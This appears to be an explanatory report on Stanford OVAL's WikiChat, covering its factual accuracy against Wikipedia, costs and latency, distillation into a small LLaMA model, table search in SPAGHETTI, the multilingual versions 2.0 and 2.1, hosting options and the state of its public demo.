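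Wikipedia also contains mistakes, and WikiChat's lab later measured how often its statements contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches for conflicting passages and presents them to a person. The researchers ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23 of them. From this the researchers estimated that 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia, give or take 1.7 percentage points, contradict another statement there. They treat this as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

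In the team's larger collection of contradictions, more than half were about numbers, and 42% of these were off by one, often in a date. In another case, the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. The 2023 version of WikiChat could not have repeated this error because it did not search tables, but the later version that does search them could.

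The 3.3% measures contradictions between Wikipedia articles, not false statements. When two articles disagree, one may be right, and an error that no other article contradicts is not counted. Still, the figure is about as large as WikiChat's 2.7% of unsupported claims. Contradictions also make fact-checking verdicts less certain. The same team found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a widely used fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, could have been labelled as refuted if the annotators had looked at a different article. At 97.3%, WikiChat is therefore near the point where a higher score against Wikipedia would no longer clearly mean more truthful answers.

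### Tests by others, and assistants with search today

No outside team appears to have repeated the conversation test. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested WikiChat on a different task, judging whether statements collected by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact were true or false. WikiChat on a version of GPT-3.5 reached a macro F1 score of 54.0%. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for true and false statements, giving both equal weight regardless of which is more common.

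| System | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| WikiChat on GPT-3.5 | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 without search | 59.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with one web search tool (DuckDuckGo) | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with another web search tool (Cohere) | 64.7% |

WikiChat scored lower than a related model with no search, although the difference is smaller than the 5.8-point margin of error on that model's score. Two other systems that Tian and colleagues built on Wikipedia did even worse, at around 50%, which suggests that relying on Wikipedia was the main problem. Politicians' remarks are often about matters that only the news covers.

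The task also fits WikiChat's design badly. Its last stage, which polishes replies for conversation, deleted the true-or-false verdict from the end of its answers until Tian and colleagues changed the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate WikiChat is when answering questions about subjects in Wikipedia, but it is a reason for developers not to use WikiChat as a general fact-checker.

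Assistants that search the web still make statements that their sources do not support. Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't …* that one in nine factual claims (about 11%) in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacks support in the pages they cite. The comparable figures are 41% of sentences for Bing Chat in early 2023 and 2.7% of claims for WikiChat, but all three come from different questions and different ways of counting. The Google and Bing figures also measure whether the cited pages support a statement, whereas the WikiChat team accepted support from anywhere in Wikipedia. The figures suggest that search assistants have improved since 2023, but they cannot show whether WikiChat would still make fewer unsupported claims.

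Results for other kinds of question are worse. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and found all of them bad at citing news. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, sometimes even after the charity had published its corrections.

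## Running WikiChat: the smaller model, more languages and the public demo

In 2023, WikiChat running on GPT-4 took an average of 26.6 seconds to reply and cost 19.6 cents per claim, or about 71 cents for a typical reply of 3.6 claims. GPT-4 alone replied in 5.8 seconds for under 2 cents.

### What a reply cost, and why

Semnani and colleagues report costs per claim. The costs per reply in the table are these figures multiplied by the average number of claims. The team ran the LLaMA versions on its own hardware and treated their cost as negligible.

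| System | Claims per reply | Cost per claim | Cost per reply | Time per claim | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat on GPT-4 | 3.6 | 19.6¢ | 71¢ | 7.4 s | 26.6 s |
| GPT-4 alone | 2.5 | 0.7¢ | 1.8¢ | 2.3 s | 5.8 s |
| WikiChat on GPT-3.5 | 3.5 | 9.9¢ | 35¢ | 4.1 s | 14.4 s |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 2.2 | 0.1¢ | 0.2¢ | 0.5 s | 1.1 s |
| WikiChat on LLaMA | 3.3 | negligible | negligible | 2.3 s | 7.6 s |
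| LLaMA alone | 2.0 | negligible | negligible | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |

These 2023 figures are a poor guide to what WikiChat would cost now, but the reasons it cost more than GPT-4 alone still apply. WikiChat makes about ten calls to the model per reply, and a reply cost 40 times as much as one from GPT-4 alone, so each call cost about four times as much as a plain reply. This is probably because most of WikiChat's prompts contain several worked examples, which the model has to process again at every call, while the prompt for GPT-4 alone had none.

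WikiChat took four to five times as long to reply as GPT-4 alone. The delay grew less than the cost because WikiChat makes some of its calls at the same time. The search took about 0.2 seconds per reply, and nearly all the rest of the time was spent waiting for GPT-4.

About half of the 40 people in the user study chatted with WikiChat, and five of them complained that it was slow. At the average cost per reply, a five-reply conversation like those in the study came to about $3.50.

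### Training a small model on every stage

The team put off working on speed until WikiChat's answers were good enough. It then turned to distillation, with the GPT-4 version of WikiChat as the teacher.

To train a smaller model, the team had a simulated user discuss 750 Wikipedia articles with WikiChat running on GPT-4. The articles covered head, tail and recent topics, and none were used in the accuracy test. The team recorded the instruction, input and output of every GPT-4 call, which gave 37,499 examples. That is about ten per reply if each conversation had five replies, as in the accuracy test, and it fits the number of calls WikiChat makes. The team held back 5% of the conversations for checking and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the rest.

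This one model learned all the stages. WikiChat still calls it separately for each stage, but sends only the instruction and the input. The model was trained on thousands of examples, so the prompt no longer needs any, and the model has much less text to process in each call.

Semnani and colleagues also shortened the small model's output. They removed GPT-4's written reasoning in stages 5 and 7 from the training examples, so the model gives its verdict straight away. They also merged stages 6 and 7, so it writes the final reply without a separate draft. They saw no drop in accuracy or conversation quality from these cuts. They suggest that a model may need written reasoning when it works from a handful of examples, but can learn the task from inputs and outputs alone when it has enough examples.

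A first, simple implementation of the small model took about 15 seconds per claim. The shorter outputs, the merged stages and faster software for running the model cut this to 2.3 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

Users wait for the whole reply, which took WikiChat on LLaMA 7.6 seconds, almost two seconds longer than GPT-4 alone, because WikiChat makes more claims. It was 3.5 times as fast as WikiChat on GPT-4. The paper concludes that the small model is as fast as GPT-4 because the two took the same time per claim.

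The "negligible" cost does not include the chip. A busy service can spread that expense over many replies, but one with few users pays for a machine that is mostly idle. The small model also suits organisations with confidential documents, because it can run on their own computers without sending conversations to OpenAI.

### How much accuracy the small model loses

The paper's abstract promises distillation "with minimal loss of quality". WikiChat on LLaMA reached 91.1% factual accuracy, compared with 40.9% for LLaMA alone and 97.3% for WikiChat on GPT-4. The loss looks small in these terms, but larger when counted in errors. This table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia did not support:

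| Topics | LLaMA alone | WikiChat on LLaMA | WikiChat on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 16.1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Tail | 78.8 | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Recent | 82.3 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 59.1 | 8.9 | 2.7 |

Distillation more than tripled the share of unsupported claims, and on recent topics it multiplied it by six. A user of WikiChat on GPT-4 would meet about one unsupported claim in every ten replies. With the small model it would be about one in every three or four:

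3.6 claims × 2.7% ≈ 0.10 unsupported claims per reply

3.3 claims × 8.9% ≈ 0.29 unsupported claims per reply

"Minimal" therefore understates the drop in factual accuracy, which WikiChat is meant to improve. The word fits the conversation scores better, since the small model's averages were within 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 5 of its teacher's. The model still did very well for its size. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 alone and about as accurate as WikiChat on GPT-3.5, which scored 89.2%.

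The small model has difficulty partly because it has to fact-check claims from its own memory, which is much weaker than GPT-4's. With LLaMA, WikiChat rejected 54.0% of the model's claims on tail topics and 64.4% on recent ones, so it has more false claims to catch than with GPT-4.

The small model also seems more likely to include irrelevant details in its replies. In its conversation about the 2023 Australian Open, it gave the correct finalists and score. When the simulated user asked how Djokovic had played throughout the tournament, it replied that he had beaten his opponents in straight sets and dropped only one set, which is contradictory if taken literally. It added that he had beaten Sebastian Korda at the Adelaide International, a different tournament. The team found no factual errors in this conversation but marked one detail as irrelevant.

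The small model that developers can download also differs from the one in the paper. The tests used the original LLaMA, but the model the lab released in January 2024 is a version of its successor, LLaMA-2, according to the model card by Semnani and colleagues. The card gives no accuracy score, so 91.1% is only an estimate for the downloadable model.

### Adding tables and infoboxes

The 2023 system ignored tables and infoboxes, the summary panels beside many articles. *SPAGHETTI* (Zhang, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) describes a question-answering system from the same lab that uses both. It collects evidence from four sources at once: Wikipedia's text, its tables and infoboxes, the database Wikidata, and claims that the language model makes and Wikipedia supports. A language model then writes one answer from all the evidence.

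The team extracted 9 million tables and infoboxes and turned each into a line of text that a search model can index. A row in the article on Arundhati Roy, for example, becomes a list of labels and values, with "The God of Small Things" as the title, Flamingo as the publisher and 1997 as the year. Each table also keeps its section title and up to two sentences before and after it, because a table often makes little sense without them. ColBERT, WikiChat's search model, had been trained on ordinary passages, so the team trained it further on pairs of questions and tables.

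Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CompMix, a set of questions whose answers come from different parts of Wikipedia and Wikidata. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer, and an expert checked a smaller sample.

| System | Correct according to GPT-4 (2,764 questions) | Correct according to the expert (100 other questions) |
|---|---|---|
| SPAGHETTI on GPT-4 | 81.9% | 92% |
| GPT-4 alone | 78.4% | 81% |
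| SPAGHETTI on GPT-3.5 | 75.3% | 84% |
| SPAGHETTI on the distilled LLaMA | 70.4% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 69.9% | 74% |

Adding tables to the text slightly raised the GPT-3.5 version's accuracy on CompMix, a separate set of questions, from 71.1% to 74.5%, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues note that the answers to many CompMix questions appear in several places, so the test may understate the value of tables for facts that appear only in tables.

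SPAGHETTI used the distilled LLaMA model from the WikiChat paper, and even with all four sources it did worse than GPT-4 answering from memory. The question writers chose subjects that interested them, so many were probably familiar subjects, on which GPT-4 needs little help. This isn't a direct test of WikiChat, because it used single questions rather than conversations. But it suggests that a small model with search may not beat a large one without it when users mostly ask about well-known subjects.

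The best version made five real mistakes in the hand-checked sample. In four of them, the system had found the answer but chose wrongly among conflicting or misleading pieces of evidence. The fifth occurred because no source contained the answer.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Version 2.0 came out in August 2024. It searched Wikipedia in ten languages, including tables and infoboxes, and worked with more than a hundred language models. According to the release notes on SourceForge, it also included instructions for using WikiChat with other documents. For example, Stanford OVAL's *WikiChat v2.0* (2024) lists a downloadable index of papers from the preprint server arXiv.

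Version 2.1, released in April 2025, raised the number of Wikipedias to 25, adding Arabic, Ukrainian, Korean, Thai and others. The SourceForge notes also list changes to the original stages. WikiChat now cites its sources within the reply. The model writes its own answer and extracts the claims in one step, which saves a call to the model. A language model now reorders the search results, an option introduced in version 2.0, whereas the original system reordered them by date. The notes describe the search as faster and more accurate but give no measurements.

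Version 2.0 does not include the small model. Developers who want it have to use version 1.0, without the tables, the other languages and the citations. Lam and Semnani have since told their students that o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, is fast enough without special training. They give no timings, but distillation evidently mattered less to the lab once it could use faster models.

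### Answering from articles in another language

The newer versions can answer a question in one language from an article in another. They use a multilingual embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model learns to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever their language.

WikiChat converts every passage into numbers in advance and stores them. When a question arrives, it converts the search query in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. A language model that reads both the passages' language and the user's then extracts the relevant facts and replies in the user's language. If someone asks in English about *Hell's Kitchen Suomi*, a Finnish television series on the team's list of little-known topics, version 2.1 can also search the Finnish Wikipedia, which may well say more about it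 than the English one does.

Version 2.0 used the embedding model M3, which covers more than 100 languages. Its developers trained it on 17 collections of questions and matching passages, along with some artificial examples. Version 2.1 replaced M3 with a model from the software company Snowflake.

Names remain a problem. Lam and Semnani give the example of Hsiang-Tsung Kung, whose name in Chinese is 孔祥重. A system that doesn't match both names to the same person may miss relevant facts or reject a true claim. Lam and Semnani suggest linking such names through Wikidata, which has a single entry for each person.

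The multilingual versions appear to have no published accuracy test. The 97.3% comes from English conversations and the English Wikipedia, and Semnani and colleagues warned in 2023 that results in other languages would depend on how well the language models and search systems handled them. The other Wikipedias also differ in size and in how closely their editors check articles. A developer who wants to offer WikiChat in Thai or Hungarian would have to test it in that language first.

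### Using Stanford's search or hosting a copy

Developers can send WikiChat's searches to Stanford's server or run the search themselves. Stanford's search interface is free but limits how many requests each user can make. In version 2.0, it covered more than 180 million embeddings. According to the project's instructions, as copied by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, developers who ran that version's index themselves needed about 500 GB of disk space and 55 GB of memory.

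Stanford's interface is the obvious choice for a trial, but one drawback for permanent use is privacy, since each search query reveals something about what the user asked. Hosting the index yourself only partly solves this problem if the language model still runs on another company's servers.

The other drawback is that the Wikipedia copy may be out of date. The address of the version 2.1 search contains the date 20 March 2025, evidently the date of the copy. If the lab hasn't updated it since, WikiChat can't look up later events, and its advantage on recent topics will shrink every month. In the 2023 user study, by contrast, the team searched a copy from the day of the study.

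The Stanford OVAL lab has released *wikipedia*, a collection of cleaned Wikipedia text in ten languages that a developer can use to build an index. Its copies date from April to November 2024, so to cover more recent events, a developer would have to download a newer copy of Wikipedia and process it with the lab's code.

WikiChat's code has the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Meta's LLaMA-2 licence covers the distilled models, and users must accept it before downloading them. Wikipedia's text has a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source and release adapted versions under the same terms.

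### The public demo

The lab also put WikiChat on a public website to study how people use it. Lam and Semnani reported in a lecture from 2025 or later that the site had received more than 35,000 questions in over ten languages. These figures show that people tried the multilingual version, but they don't measure how accurate its answers were.

Stanford OVAL's *What is WikiChat?*, an undated notice for visitors to the site, explains that the default version ran on GPT-3.5 to save time and money. Visitors had to select "Most Factual" in the sidebar to get the GPT-4 version, which had the best test scores. The notice cites an accuracy of 97.9%, but that figure comes from the GPT-4 version in the user study. In the paper's tests, WikiChat was 89.2% accurate with an older GPT-3.5 model, which is probably closer to what most visitors got.

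The lab stores the conversations for research. According to the notice, it collects only the text that visitors submit. That text may include personal details. The notice covers only the lab's own database, not what the company that runs the language model does with the text.

Development has nearly stopped. A copy of Stanford OVAL's GitHub page shows that by November 2025 WikiChat was no longer among the lab's ten most recently updated projects, though the lab still featured it at the top. DEV.co, a company that installs open-source software, lists 2.1 as the latest version and 31 January 2026 as the date of the last update. *stanford-oval/WikiChat*, beam's page tracking the project's activity, lists the last change as eight months ago and classes the project as "dying". If both dates refer to the same update, nobody changed the code between January and about October 2026.

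No recent source confirms that the demo or Stanford's search interface still works in late 2026. The code remains usable without them, but anyone adopting WikiChat now should expect to host the index and maintain the software themselves.
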